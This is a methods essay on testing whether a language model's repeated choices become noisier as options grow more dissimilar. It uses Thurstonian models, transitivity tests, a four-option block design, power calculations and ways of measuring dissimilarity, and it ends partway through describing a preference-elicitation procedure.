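# Testing whether language model choice variability grows with option dissimilarity

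## Noisy choices, utilities and unlike options

A language model normally writes by drawing each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution it has computed. The same question, whether about a fact or a preference, can therefore get different answers. To study a model's preferences, researchers ask it the same question many times and count the answers. For some pairs of options the model gives the same answer every time, while for others its answers split almost evenly. A split can arise because the model values the two options about equally, or because the options are so different in kind that the model weighs them inconsistently.

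When a model chooses between $900 and $1,000, the options differ only in amount, and most people would expect it to pick the larger sum nearly every time. If the model instead chooses between $1,000 and a week of good health for a stranger, and picks the week of health 580 times in 1,000, it may value the week at slightly more than $1,000. The same count could also arise if the model values the week much more highly, but the rate at which it trades health against money varies so much between attempts that it still picks the money 420 times.

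### Forced choices and inconsistency rates

A forced choice is a question that offers two options and requires the model to pick one, so it cannot call them equal or decline to answer. The choice probability $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$, estimated as the share of $x$ picks when the question is repeated many times. Since the model must pick one option, $p(y,x) = 1 - p(x,y)$. Near an even split, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05 after 100 independent repetitions and 0.016 after 1,000. A model with no preference could therefore easily pick $x$ 58 times out of 100, but would be very unlikely to pick it 580 times out of 1,000.

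Choice variability is how evenly repeated choices between the same two options split. One summary is the chance that two repetitions disagree, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option. This chance is 0.5 for an even split, 0.32 for an 80 to 20 split and 0.02 for a 99 to 1 split.

Researchers who study people's choices report much the same quantity, which they call an inconsistency rate. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), a review of research on choice, reports that people shown the same pair of gambles twice typically change their choice about a quarter of the time if the gambles have roughly equal average payoffs. The review also describes an experiment in which John Hey gave 53 participants the same hundred choices in five sessions. They reversed 11 percent of their choices between the first and second sessions and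 9 percent between the fourth and fifth. Only one participant made identical choices in the last three sessions. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) notes that such reversals happen even when very little time passes between the two choices.

### Thurstone's model

The usual way to turn split choices into utilities goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he considered a single observer who compares each pair of things many times, such as weights to lift, shades of gray or specimens of handwriting, and is not allowed to answer "equal". The same specimen does not strike the observer the same way every time, so Thurstone described each one by a distribution of impressions on a scale. With utility as the scale, this becomes a model of preference. Mazeika and colleagues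 later fitted a model of this kind to the answers of language models.

The model works as follows. At each choice, option $x$ has a utility $U_x$, a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. Option $y$ has its own draw $U_y$. The higher draw wins, so the agent picks $x$ whenever the difference $U_x - U_y$ is above zero. If the two draws are jointly normal, their difference is normal too. Its mean is $\mu_x - \mu_y$, the utility gap. Its variance is

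$$s(x,y)^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(U_x, U_y),$$

and the square root of this, $s(x,y)$, is the pair noise. A normal variable with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ exceeds zero with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$. Hence

$$p(x,y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{s(x,y)}\right).$$

Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to a choice probability gives a z-value, $z(x,y) = \Phi^{-1}(p(x,y))$, which equals the utility gap divided by the pair noise. An even split has a z-value of 0, and choice probabilities of 0.69, 0.84 and 0.977 have z-values of about 0.5, 1 and 2.

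Thurstone worked through several cases of his law, each with its own simplifying assumptions. Three versions of the model matter for unlike options:

- In the equal-noise model (Thurstone's Case V), $s(x,y)$ is the same for every pair, so only the utility gap moves the choice probability.
- In the own-variance model (Case III), the errors are independent and each option has its own variance, so $s(x,y)^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$.
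- In the correlated-error model, the covariance term stays in, and the noise of a pair can depend on the particular two options in it.

Thurstone wrote that the equal-noise assumption "should not be made without experimental test". He also saw that estimating a separate correlation for every pair would leave more unknowns than observations, a problem that any correlated-error model must avoid.

Similarity between options can affect choice noise through the covariance of their errors. In Thurstone's example, an observer in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both of two handwriting specimens, so the two errors largely cancel when the specimens are compared. Similarly, suppose money counts for more on some attempts than on others, so that the utilities of $900 and $1,000 each vary with a standard deviation of 5. If the two draws have a correlation of 0.98, the variance of their difference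 is $25 + 25 - 49 = 1$, and the pair noise is 1. If the utility of a week of health also has a standard deviation of 5, but its errors are independent of the errors on money, the pair noise between health and either sum is $\sqrt{50}$, about 7.1. With a utility gap of 1 in both pairs, the better option is chosen 84 percent of the time within money and 56 percent of the time between money and health, even though all three options are equally noisy on their own.

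Thurstone also described an opposite effect. When an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbor look worse, the errors move in opposite directions and the pair noise grows. He expected this contrast to be strongest for things with few other features to distract the observer, such as lifted weights, and slight for complex things such as handwriting. Contrast, as well as unlikeness, could therefore change the correlation between errors.

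Thurstone defined the scale as whatever spacing makes impressions follow a normal curve, so the curve is an assumption rather than a finding. He added that the definition can be tested, because the spacing should come out the same whichever specimen serves as the yardstick. The scale also has no natural zero or unit, so statisticians set both by convention. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, illustrates this with a study of 303 students in Vienna who compared six European universities two at a time. The analysis set Stockholm, the least popular, at zero and the noise of every pair at 1. London then came out at 0.982 and Paris at 0.561, so the fitted probability that a student prefers London to Paris is $\Phi(0.982 - 0.561) = 0.66$. Multiplying every utility and every noise term by ten would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so saying that two pairs have "the same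 utility gap" makes sense only if both gaps are in the same unit.

### A small gap or a lot of noise

Choice probability depends only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise, so very different pairs can have the same choice probability. The numbers below are invented and scaled so that the noise for a pair of money options is 1.

| Pair | Utility gap | Pair noise | z-value | Choice probability |
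|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 against $990 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Week of health against $1,000 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.58 |

Two repetitions disagree 49 percent of the time on both pairs, so the inconsistency rate does not distinguish them. The rate would also be the same if the week of health were worth 0.2 more than $1,000 and the pair noise were 1. But a model gives up 0.2 units of utility when it takes $990 over $1,000, and 2 units when it takes $1,000 over the week of health, which it does on 42 percent of its attempts. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) makes this point about human buyers. People choose at random between options with a small utility gap, but also between health insurance plans that differ a good deal in value and are hard to compare, so their mistakes can lose them a lot of value.

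Comparing the raw inconsistency rates of unlike and alike pairs therefore cannot show that unlikeness makes choices noisier, because the unlike pairs might just have smaller utility gaps. The answers to a single pair cannot separate the two explanations, however many times the researcher repeats the question.

Several pairs that share options can separate the utility gap from the noise. Under the equal-noise model, z-values add along a chain: $z(x,w) = z(x,y) + z(y,w)$. Suppose $x$ beats $y$ 69 percent of the time and $y$ beats $w$ 69 percent of the time. Each step has a z-value of 0.5, so $x$ should beat $w$ with a z-value of 1, which is 84 percent of the time. If $x$ beats $w$ only 75 percent of the time, the z-value is 0.67, and the pair noise of $x$ and $w$ must be about one and a half times that of the other two pairs. The first two pairs give the utility gap between $x$ and $w$, so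 the direct comparison can be used to estimate the noise.

### Transitivity

Two older conditions on choice probabilities test the same thing more coarsely. Both concern three options where $x$ usually beats $y$ and $y$ usually beats $w$. Weak stochastic transitivity requires $x$ to beat $w$ at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires $p(x,w)$ to be at least as large as both $p(x,y)$ and $p(y,w)$. If $p(x,y)$ is 0.6 and $p(y,w)$ is 0.8, then $p(x,w)$ must be at least 0.5 under the weak condition and at least 0.8 under the strong one.

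The equal-noise model implies strong transitivity, because choice probabilities depend only on utility gaps and the gap between $x$ and $w$ is the sum of the two smaller gaps. A clear violation of strong transitivity is evidence that noise differs between pairs. Finding no violations proves little, since noise can vary moderately without pushing a probability below the threshold. The chain of z-values gives a sharper test because it predicts a specific number rather than just an inequality.

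Weak transitivity holds in every version of the Thurstonian model, because the option with the higher mean utility always has a choice probability above one half, and means on a single scale cannot form a cycle. People's choices do sometimes form cycles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) offered people five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Some participants preferred the larger prize in every comparison of neighboring gambles but preferred the better odds when comparing the two extremes. Rieskamp and colleagues note that Tversky had preselected these participants for inconsistent behavior, and that violations of weak transitivity are rare in the wider literature. When a cycle does occur, the model cannot reproduce it, however the noise for each pair is adjusted.

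He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, describe a condition between these two that they call moderate transitivity. It requires the probability that $x$ beats $w$ to be higher than the smaller of the probabilities that $x$ beats $y$ and that $y$ beats $w$, unless all three are equal. In the example with 0.6 and 0.8, $x$ must beat $w$ with a probability above 0.6. He and Natenzon prove that the condition holds exactly when the choice probabilities can be written as an increasing function of a utility gap divided by a distance between the options. This is a distance in the mathematical sense, so going from $x$ to $w$ directly is never longer than going by way of $y$. Thurstone's pair noise is such a distance, provided no two options have perfectly correlated errors, so the correlated-error model must then satisfy moderate transitivity. In the chain above, where both steps had a probability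 of 69 percent, extra noise could lower the probability that $x$ beats $w$ from 84 percent toward 69 percent, but not below it.

### What people do

Psychologists and economists have found that people choose more predictably between similar options than between dissimilar ones when the difference in value is the same. In 1969 Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. According to He and Natenzon, the inmates identified the larger one 85 percent of the time when the shapes were similar and 67 percent when they were not, although the difference in area was the same. The difference in value here is the difference in area, which can be measured exactly, so the experiment comes very close to an ideal test. The two percentages correspond to z-values of 1.04 and 0.44, which implies about 2.4 times as much noise for the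 dissimilar shapes.

Choices between gambles show a similar pattern. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer first adjusted two lotteries, one risky and one safer, until a participant chose each about half the time. They then added a third lottery with a better prize and better odds than the safer one. Participants chose it over the safer lottery 95 percent of the time but over the risky one only 78 percent of the time, though their earlier choices had implied that those two were equally good. He and Natenzon present these data as violating strong but not moderate transitivity. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, start from the premise that, for a given difference in value, options are easier to compare when they share features. They found that measures of comparison difficulty built on this premise predict both errors and inconsistency in people's choices.

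Pair noise does not explain every result in this literature. Mellers and Biagini reanalyzed data on three gambles with equal average payoffs, which Rieskamp and colleagues describe. People preferred a 29 percent chance of $3.00 to a 5 percent chance of $17.50 with a probability of 0.59, and preferred that 5 percent chance to a 9 percent chance of $9.70 with a probability of 0.72. If noise were equal across pairs, they would prefer the 29 percent chance to the 9 percent chance with a probability of about 0.79, but the figure was 0.51. No Thurstonian model permits a figure below the 0.59 of the weaker step. The proportions were converted from ratings of preference strength, so the second decimal is not very reliable. Mellers and Biagini suggested that similar odds make people attend more to the difference in prizes. If so, the utility difference in the numerator of Thurstone's fraction depends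 on the pair, as does the noise in the denominator.

An option may also be noisy regardless of what it is compared with. In an experiment by Jerome Busemeyer, people chose between a sure amount and one of two gambles. Both gambles had an average payoff of zero, but one had a standard deviation of 5 cents and the other 50 cents. When the sure amount was a loss of one cent, people chose the low-variance gamble 75 percent of the time and the high-variance gamble 56 percent of the time. When it was a gain of one cent, the figures were 30 and 50 percent. Choices involving the high-variance gamble stayed close to even in both cases, which its own variance could explain without any effect of dissimilarity.

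Si's deeper objection is that most human data pool the choices of many people. In one experiment on snacks, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 percent, as if chocolate and fruit were hard to compare. Si shows that a population can produce exactly these numbers even if each person always follows a fixed ranking, as long as some people like fruit best. In the two experiments that Si reanalyzed, on snacks and on judgments of image similarity, differences between people explained the violations of strong transitivity better than difficulty of comparison did. This explanation does not fit every pattern. For example, no mixture of people who each respond only to utility gaps can produce probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 for three such comparisons.

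Si remarks that researchers can rarely get the full set of choice frequencies the theory calls for, from one individual over all pairs. They can get it from a language model, because they can ask the same model the same question a thousand times without fatigue or memory of earlier attempts affecting its answers. The problem returns if the analyst pools answers from several models, or from several wordings that each push the model toward a different fixed answer.

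### Indifference, incompleteness and the question itself

Standard utility theory assumes that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent, meaning it regards them as equally good. If the agent is indifferent, any small improvement to one option settles the choice. An agent with incomplete preferences violates the assumption because, for some pair, it neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good. For example, someone might be unable to rank a week of a stranger's health against $1,000, and find $1,010 no easier to rank against it. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern.

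A forced choice produces an answer in all of these cases, and a nearly even split is compatible with each. A Thurstonian model cannot represent incompleteness, because it gives every option a mean, and any two means are either equal or ordered. It can represent only that choices between two options are noisy. Heavy noise in unlike pairs may or may not be a sign of incompleteness, but that question arises only if the noise exists.

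To test for this effect, a researcher needs a measure of dissimilarity (how unlike two options are in kind) that doesn't depend on the choices being studied. The distance that He and Natenzon use is unsuitable because they infer it from choices. If $x$ beats $y$ more often than it beats $w$, although $w$ is no better than $y$, their theory implies that $x$ is closer to $y$ than to $w$. Using that distance to explain the same choices would be circular. Encouragingly, though, in the lottery data and in an experiment on how female frogs choose mates by their calls, the inferred distances ranked pairs in the same order as ordinary geometric distance between the options' measurable attributes.

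The question is whether pair noise rises with dissimilarity at a fixed utility gap. In Thurstone's terms, one can take pairs with the same $\mu_x - \mu_y$, order them by an independent measure of dissimilarity, and check whether $s(x,y)$ grows along that order. Suppose the noise were twice as large for unlike pairs as for alike ones. If the model chose the higher-utility option 84 percent of the time between two money options, it would do so 69 percent of the time between money and health at the same gap. With a gap of zero, choices would split 50-50 in both cases, so evenly matched pairs are the least informative for this test.

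To show that choice variability grows with dissimilarity, the extra noise in pairs of money and health has to remain after each option is given its own variance. Higher average noise in those pairs would not be enough, because health might be noisy against everything, including other amounts of health, as Busemeyer's wild gamble was against any sure sum.

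## Choosing options and measuring how unlike they are

Four options are convenient for comparing choices within and between two categories. The idea goes back to a story that He and Natenzon retell in L. J. Savage's version. A child in a shop cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell, and the child still cannot decide. When a parent makes the child choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell.

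### The four-option block

To turn the story into measurements, the researcher uses a block of four options. Two are from category A, a better one written $a$ and a worse one written $a'$, and two are from category B, a better one written $b$ and a worse one written $b'$. Category A might be sums of money for a stranger, and category B periods of good health for a stranger. The researcher asks the language model to choose within each of the six pairs many times. The choice probabilities below are invented. The last column uses the first three rows to show what the equal-noise model would predict for the rest, by adding z-values along the chain from $a$ to $a'$ to $b$ to $b'$.

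| Pair | Choice probability | z-value | Equal-noise prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $a'$ | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| $b$ over $b'$ | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| $a'$ over $b$ | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| $a'$ over $b'$ | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| $a$ over $b'$ | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.996 |

In a direct comparison, $a$ beats $a'$ with a z-value of 1.28. But replacing $a'$ with $a$ in the comparison with $b$ raises the z-value only from 0.126 to 0.524, or by 0.40. If the noise is the same for every cross-category pair, and we call it $s_X$, then

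$$z(a,b) - z(a',b) = \frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{s_X} - \frac{\mu_{a'} - \mu_b}{s_X} = \frac{\mu_a - \mu_{a'}}{s_X} = 0.40.$$

For the within-category comparison, the same utility gap divided by $s_A$, the noise between two money options, is 1.28. So $s_X / s_A = 1.28/0.40 \approx 3.2$. The mean utility of $b$ cancels out, so the researcher doesn't need to know what a week of health is worth in money.

If $s_A$ is 1 and the mean utility of $b'$ is 0, the mean utilities of $b$, $a'$ and $a$ are 1.28, 1.68 and 2.97. The model picks $a$ over $b$ only 70 percent of the time but picks $a$ over $a'$ 90 percent of the time, even though the utility gap between $a$ and $b$ (1.68) is larger than the gap between $a$ and $a'$ (1.28).

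The assumption of constant cross-category noise can fail, but the block lets us check it. If the noise is constant, improving $a'$ to $a$ should move the z-value by the same amount against $b'$ as against $b$, and here the two figures are 0.391 and 0.399. The ratio is also less sensitive to the assumption than it looks, because $a'$ and $b$ are nearly even and a small gap stays small whatever noise it is divided by. Even if the noise between $a'$ and $b$ were only 1, as low as between two sums of money, the noise between $a$ and $b$ would still have to be about 2.7. This is a good reason to start from a cross-category pair that splits close to 50-50 and then improve one side.

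The fourth option, $b'$, tests whether $b$ makes choices noisy whatever it is paired with. If $b$ did, choices between $b$ and $b'$ should be noisy too, but the model picks $b$ 90 percent of the time. No set of separate variances for the four options can reproduce all six probabilities.

### How many repetitions a block needs

The effect in the example is large, but a researcher who repeated each question 20 times would probably miss it. The standard error of an estimated z-value after $n$ independent repetitions is approximately

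$$\mathrm{SE}(z) \approx \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{\varphi(z)},$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $z$. With 20 repetitions this gives 0.29 for a choice probability of 0.70 and 0.28 for 0.55. The difference between the two z-values then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.29^2 + 0.28^2}$, about 0.41, which is as large as the shift of 0.40 itself. With 500 repetitions the standard error falls to about 0.08.

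The hypothesis depends on whether 0.40 is smaller than 1.28. The difference, 0.88, has a standard error of 0.56 with 20 repetitions per pair and 0.11 with 500. A little over 60 repetitions per pair would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. If cross-category noise were only 1.25 times within-category noise, an 80 percent chance would require roughly 750 repetitions per pair.

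Even 500 repetitions leave the noise ratio uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the cross-category shift runs from 0.24 to 0.56, which corresponds to noise ratios between about 2.3 and 5.4. The range is wide because the ratio divides by a small, uncertain number, so it is safer to report the inverse, 0.40/1.28 = 0.31. Averaging the shifts against $b$ and $b'$ also cuts the standard error from 0.08 to 0.06 without any new questions.

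Small samples can also produce unanimous counts, which have no finite z-value. A pair with a true choice probability of 0.90 will give 20 identical answers out of 20 about 12 percent of the time. Dropping pairs with unanimous counts would remove the most consistent ones, so it is better to fit one model to the raw counts of all pairs.

### Pooling many blocks

Suppose a researcher can collect 12,000 choices. That is enough to present each pair 500 times with 4 blocks, or 20 times with 100 blocks. If improving $a'$ to $a$ had the same effect in every block, the average cross-category shift would have a standard error of about 0.04 with either design. In practice, the effect will differ between blocks. If the true shift has a standard deviation of 0.3 across blocks, the standard error is about 0.16 with 4 blocks and 0.05 with 100. More blocks with fewer repetitions are therefore usually better,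 as long as the analysis can handle small, lopsided counts.

Repeating a question doesn't remove the quirks of that question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also asked how large a price change would make two offers equally good. Averaging repeated answers to one question reduces the random error, but the average still differs persistently from the value implied by the best single utility function. A block may have similar quirks, which can be averaged out only by using other blocks.

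The number of blocks is therefore a more accurate measure of sample size than the number of answers. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly counted each pair of items as one observation in their significance tests, although they asked about it up to 100 times, in both orders and with 50 different questions.

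Blocks that share options are not independent either. For *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) wrote 144 teaching scenarios, covering 48 teaching principles in three versions each: one that embodies the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. The principles fall into eight dimensions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose between the scenarios in all 10,296 pairs, ten times each. Using the first two versions of every principle, one could form 986 blocks that each combine two principles from different dimensions. With ten repetitions, the cross-category shift in each block would have a standard error of nearly 0.6, so detecting a typical effect would require pooling the blocks. But the blocks reuse the same 48 principles, so treating them as separate experiments would make the result look much more certain than it is.

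One solution is to resample options instead of answers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does this for a Thurstonian model of 500 concepts. It resamples the concepts 1,000 times, refits the utilities each time, and takes the confidence interval from the spread of the results. For blocks, a researcher would resample the principles, or whatever the underlying items are, along with every pair that contains them.

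Averaging choice probabilities before converting them to z-values also makes choices look noisier than they are, especially when the pairs vary a lot. For example, if one pair has a choice probability of 0.99 and another 0.50, the average of their z-values is 1.16, but their average probability is 0.745, which has a z-value of only 0.66. Cross-category pairs could therefore seem to have extra noise just because their probabilities are more spread out.

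### Measuring dissimilarity

A test with a single pair of categories can show only that noise is higher across one boundary. To show that noise grows with dissimilarity, the blocks must cover several degrees of dissimilarity. Money and store vouchers differ a little, money and health differ more, and money and the survival of a species perhaps differ more still. Ordering these pairs requires a measure of dissimilarity.

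**Category labels** are the simplest choice. The researcher sorts options into categories and compares pairs from the same category with pairs from different ones. Readers can inspect the labels, and researchers can assign them without using the model's choices. But labels treat all pairs from different categories as equally unlike, so if money and vouchers are in separate categories, they count as no more alike than money and a species. Someone also has to decide where to draw the category boundaries. Autenrieth's dimensions came from a workshop where ten experts grouped teaching principles by theme, and two principles in the same theme may still have little in common.

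**Text-embedding distance** gives a finer scale. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists serves as the measure of dissimilarity. The method works on any options that can be put into words, and anyone with the same embedding model can reproduce it. However, the distance also depends on length and phrasing. It can be small even for opposites, such as "a stranger gains $1,000" and "a stranger loses $1,000", because they share a topic and almost all their words.

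**Listed attributes** make it possible to calculate dissimilarity with an explicit formula. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, add up the absolute differences between two options' attributes, weighting each attribute by how much it matters to value, and divide the overall value difference by this sum. For example, suppose three attributes matter equally and the options are $x = (10, 7, 9)$ and $y = (3, 15, 5)$. Their totals are 26 and 23, a difference of 3, and their attributes differ by 7, 8 and 4, which add up to 19, so the ratio is 3/19, or about 0.16. If $x' = (3, 14, 9)$ replaces $x$, the total is still 26, but the attributes differ from those of $y$ by only 0, 1 and 4, so the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. The second comparison should be much easier, although the value difference is the same.

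This approach suits phone plans or lotteries, whose attributes are few and known. Money and lives saved share hardly any attributes, so the formula captures little more than the fact that each option lacks what the other has. The weights are also a problem, because they describe preferences and the obvious way to estimate them is from the choices under study. In their phone plan experiment, Shubatt and Yang avoided this by telling participants how much data a hypothetical customer used, which fixed the value of every plan. For lotteries, they estimated preferences from choices but also tried using average payoffs instead. The two versions of the ratio had a correlation of 0.98, so the estimation made little difference there.

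**Ratings** come from asking people, or another language model, how alike two options are in kind. Raters can notice that a year of education and a year of healthy life are both about a person's future, which an attribute list might miss. But raters may call two options unlike because they find it hard to choose between them, and then the ratings measure the difficulty of the choice, which they are supposed to explain. The instructions should ask raters to ignore which option is better. The model under test shouldn't be the rater, since whatever makes its choices erratic could also affect its ratings.

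All of these measures share a problem that economists have analyzed for products. *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) splits the difference between any two options into a vertical part, where quality differs and choices are most lopsided, and a horizontal part, where the options differ in kind but have equal utility. He and Natenzon prove that, under their model, choices between pairs are enough to measure each part on its own scale but not to compare the two scales. Comparing total dissimilarity across pairs therefore requires an attribute, such as price, that changes utility without changing how distinct the options are.

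In a block, the step from $a'$ to $a$ should ideally be like a change in price, making the option better without making it more or less like $b$. Under the hypothesis that noise depends on dissimilarity, noise can be constant across the four cross-category pairs only if those pairs are about equally dissimilar. So before collecting any choices, the researcher should check that the chosen measure gives $(a,b)$ and $(a',b)$ nearly the same score, and discard blocks where it does not.

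The measure also has to be final before anyone sees the choices. The invented block above satisfies moderate transitivity, so by He and Natenzon's theorem some distance must fit it. A researcher who kept adjusting the definition of dissimilarity after looking at the data would therefore be searching for a fit that is bound to exist. Having several measures to choose from is a milder version of the same problem. If there is no real effect, four unrelated measures tested at the 5 percent level give a 19 percent chance that at least one looks significant. It is best to name one main measure in advance and report the others as checks. Ford and colleagues similarly fixed their full list of price questions before they observed any responses.

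### Utility gaps that hide the noise

Cross-category pairs often have larger utility gaps than within-category pairs, so choices across categories look more consistent. A study might use $900 and $1,000 as its money options, and saving three lives and saving four as its rescue options. The gap within each category is modest, but most models will value either rescue far above either sum of money. Suppose the money options are 1 unit apart with a noise of 1, and the cross-category options are 10 units apart with a noise of 3.2. The model picks the better option 84 percent of the time within money and 99.9 percent of the time across categories. Two repetitions disagree 27 percent of the time within money and 0.2 percent of the time across categories, although the cross-category noise is more than three times larger.

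A model can prefer some categories of options to others even when little is at stake. When Blumer and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash invent 200 city names, it tended to produce them in groups of similar names, such as names based on seasons followed by names based on compass directions. The model then favored some of these groups over others in response to many of their questions.

The researcher can fix this by adjusting amounts until the categories overlap. In a pilot, the researcher varies the length of the period of health until the model picks it over $900 about half the time, much as Soltani, De Martino and Camerer tuned lotteries for each participant. Adaptive methods, which use earlier answers to choose the next pair, can find such points with fewer questions. The final estimates should come from new repetitions, because some pairs will have looked even in the pilot by luck,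 and reusing those answers would make them seem more evenly matched than they are.

Researchers don't need to estimate the gap when a question has a known right answer. Si describes how Enke and Shubatt applied this idea to lotteries by asking people which lottery had the higher average payoff, instead of which one they wanted, so that every error was visible. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models similar questions, such as which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Researchers could use such questions to check whether the method recovers noise differences correctly, but the questions involve recalling facts, and a model that is consistent about populations may still be erratic when trading money against health.

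### Pairs that are too easy

A model asked to choose between $900 and $1,000 will nearly always take the larger sum, but similarity may not be the reason. The larger sum is better in the only way the two differ. Economists call this dominance, and it makes a choice easy because there is nothing to trade off. Shubatt and Yang's formula gives dominance the maximum ratio of 1 however small the difference is, so $1,000 against $999 should be as easy as $1,000 against $500. Shrinking the difference may therefore never lower the choice probability to the 0.90 of the invented block.

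In their phone-plan experiment, participants changed their minds between repetitions of the same problem about 5 percent of the time when one plan was close to dominating the other, and more than four times as often when the tradeoffs were strongest. Controlling for the exact difference in value did not change this relationship. Every option was a phone plan, so the effect occurred within a single category. If a block compares a pair of money options where one dominates the other to a cross-category pair that has strong tradeoffs, it will produce a high noise ratio even if categories play no role.

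A fairer block has tradeoffs within each category too. The money options could be $1,000 in a year and $850 next month, instead of $1,000 and $900. The health options could differ in both the length of the healthy period and the age of the person who gets it. If the noise within such pairs is as large as the noise across categories, tradeoffs explain the pattern and unlikeness in kind adds nothing. If the cross-category noise is still larger, the case that dissimilarity itself adds noise is much stronger. Including some dominated pairs would show how much of the raw noise ratio comes from dominance.

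Checks on option quality can reintroduce dominance. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) had one language model write better and worse versions of each option and kept only the sets whose order a second model could reliably recover. This suits their aim of testing whether models respect a clear ordering. In a study of noise, the same filter would select the easiest within-category pairs and inflate the ratio. Some kinds of option also have no graded versions. Ajayi and colleagues dropped legal recognition for AI systems, for example, because it is either granted or not.

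Very lopsided choices also give little information about the z-value. Measuring it as precisely as for an even split takes nearly nine times as many repetitions when the choice probability is 0.99, and 56 times as many when it is 0.999. Ajayi and colleagues report that most of their choice probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so this problem is likely to be typical. If the model picks $a$ over $a'$ in all 500 repetitions, the researcher can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true probability is above 0.994 and the z-value above 2.5. That puts a lower bound on the noise ratio (about 6, if the cross-category shift is 0.40), but no upper bound.

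Evenly split pairs help fix the utility scale but provide no information about the noise on their own. If other pairs have already established the utility gap between two options, repeating the choice between them provides the most information about the noise when the choice probability is around 0.94. Each repetition provides about 40 percent as much information at 0.75, and about 18 percent at 0.999.

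### Length, numbers and wording

Options from different categories usually differ in surface features such as length. A sum of money takes one word, while an outcome for a stranger's health may take a sentence. Blumer and colleagues found that surface features shift models' choices when nothing else distinguishes the options. Five models chose the larger of two numbers 70 to 79 percent of the time. Most preferred baby names that start with a vowel. They were indifferent to the length of baby names but avoided the longer of two invented city names.

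A steady bias of this kind can cancel within a block. If the model dislikes the long description of $b$, the mean utility of $b$ is lower in every comparison, but it drops out when the researcher subtracts $z(a',b)$ from $z(a,b)$. Surface features can still bias the result if they change along with the improvement from $a'$ to $a$. For example, if $a$ has an extra clause describing what makes it better, the model may be responding to the clause rather than to the improvement.

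A bias toward larger numbers can also raise the apparent noise ratio. In the choice between $1,000 and $900, it pushes the choice further toward $a$, the larger sum. But it gives $a$ no advantage over $a'$ when each is compared with "7 days of good health", because both sums have the larger number. The bias therefore strengthens the within-category preference without changing the cross-category shift. Writing amounts in words, or choosing units so that the better option sometimes has the smaller number ("2 weeks" against "10 days"), can prevent this.

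Researchers can test how much these features matter by varying them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers what models would pay for features of a hotel room, includes runs with a shortened description of club access and a longer description of the harbor view that mentions famous people's boats. It also includes reworded questions. The inferred prices were least stable for Llama, and one GPT-4o run put the value of the room's floor close to zero. For blocks, researchers can write each option in a short and a long form and check whether the noise ratio stays about the same when they swap the forms.

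The effect of rewording is sometimes small. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that an alternative wording changed only a small minority of decisions. In tests of individual decisions, rewording produced a significant difference in 10 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent when the model's deployment setting changed. But a noise ratio depends on small differences between z-values, so a change too small to flip most decisions can still matter. For instance, moving $p(a,b)$ from 0.70 to 0.75 would raise the shift from 0.40 to 0.55 and lower the estimated ratio from 3.2 to 2.3.

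## Collecting repeated choices from a language model

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) describes the best-known procedure for collecting a model's choices, and several of the studies above use parts of it. The paper tests whether a model's choices fit a single utility scale. A researcher comparing noise across pairs can reuse most of the steps, but should select pairs and combine answers differently.

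### A procedure for 500 outcomes

1. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. For each pair, the prompt lists the outcomes as Option A and Option B, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B".
3. They sent the prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, the setting at which the software draws answers with the probabilities the model has computed. They then swapped the two outcomes and sent it ten more times. The choice probability is the average over both orders, so it rests on 20 answers.
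4. Asking about all 124,750 pairs would take about 2.5 million answers, so they asked about a subset. They began with random pairs, arranged so that every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted the own-variance model to the answers.
5. Among the pairs they had not yet asked about, they looked for ones with close fitted utilities whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They asked about a batch of these, refitted the model, and repeated the process.

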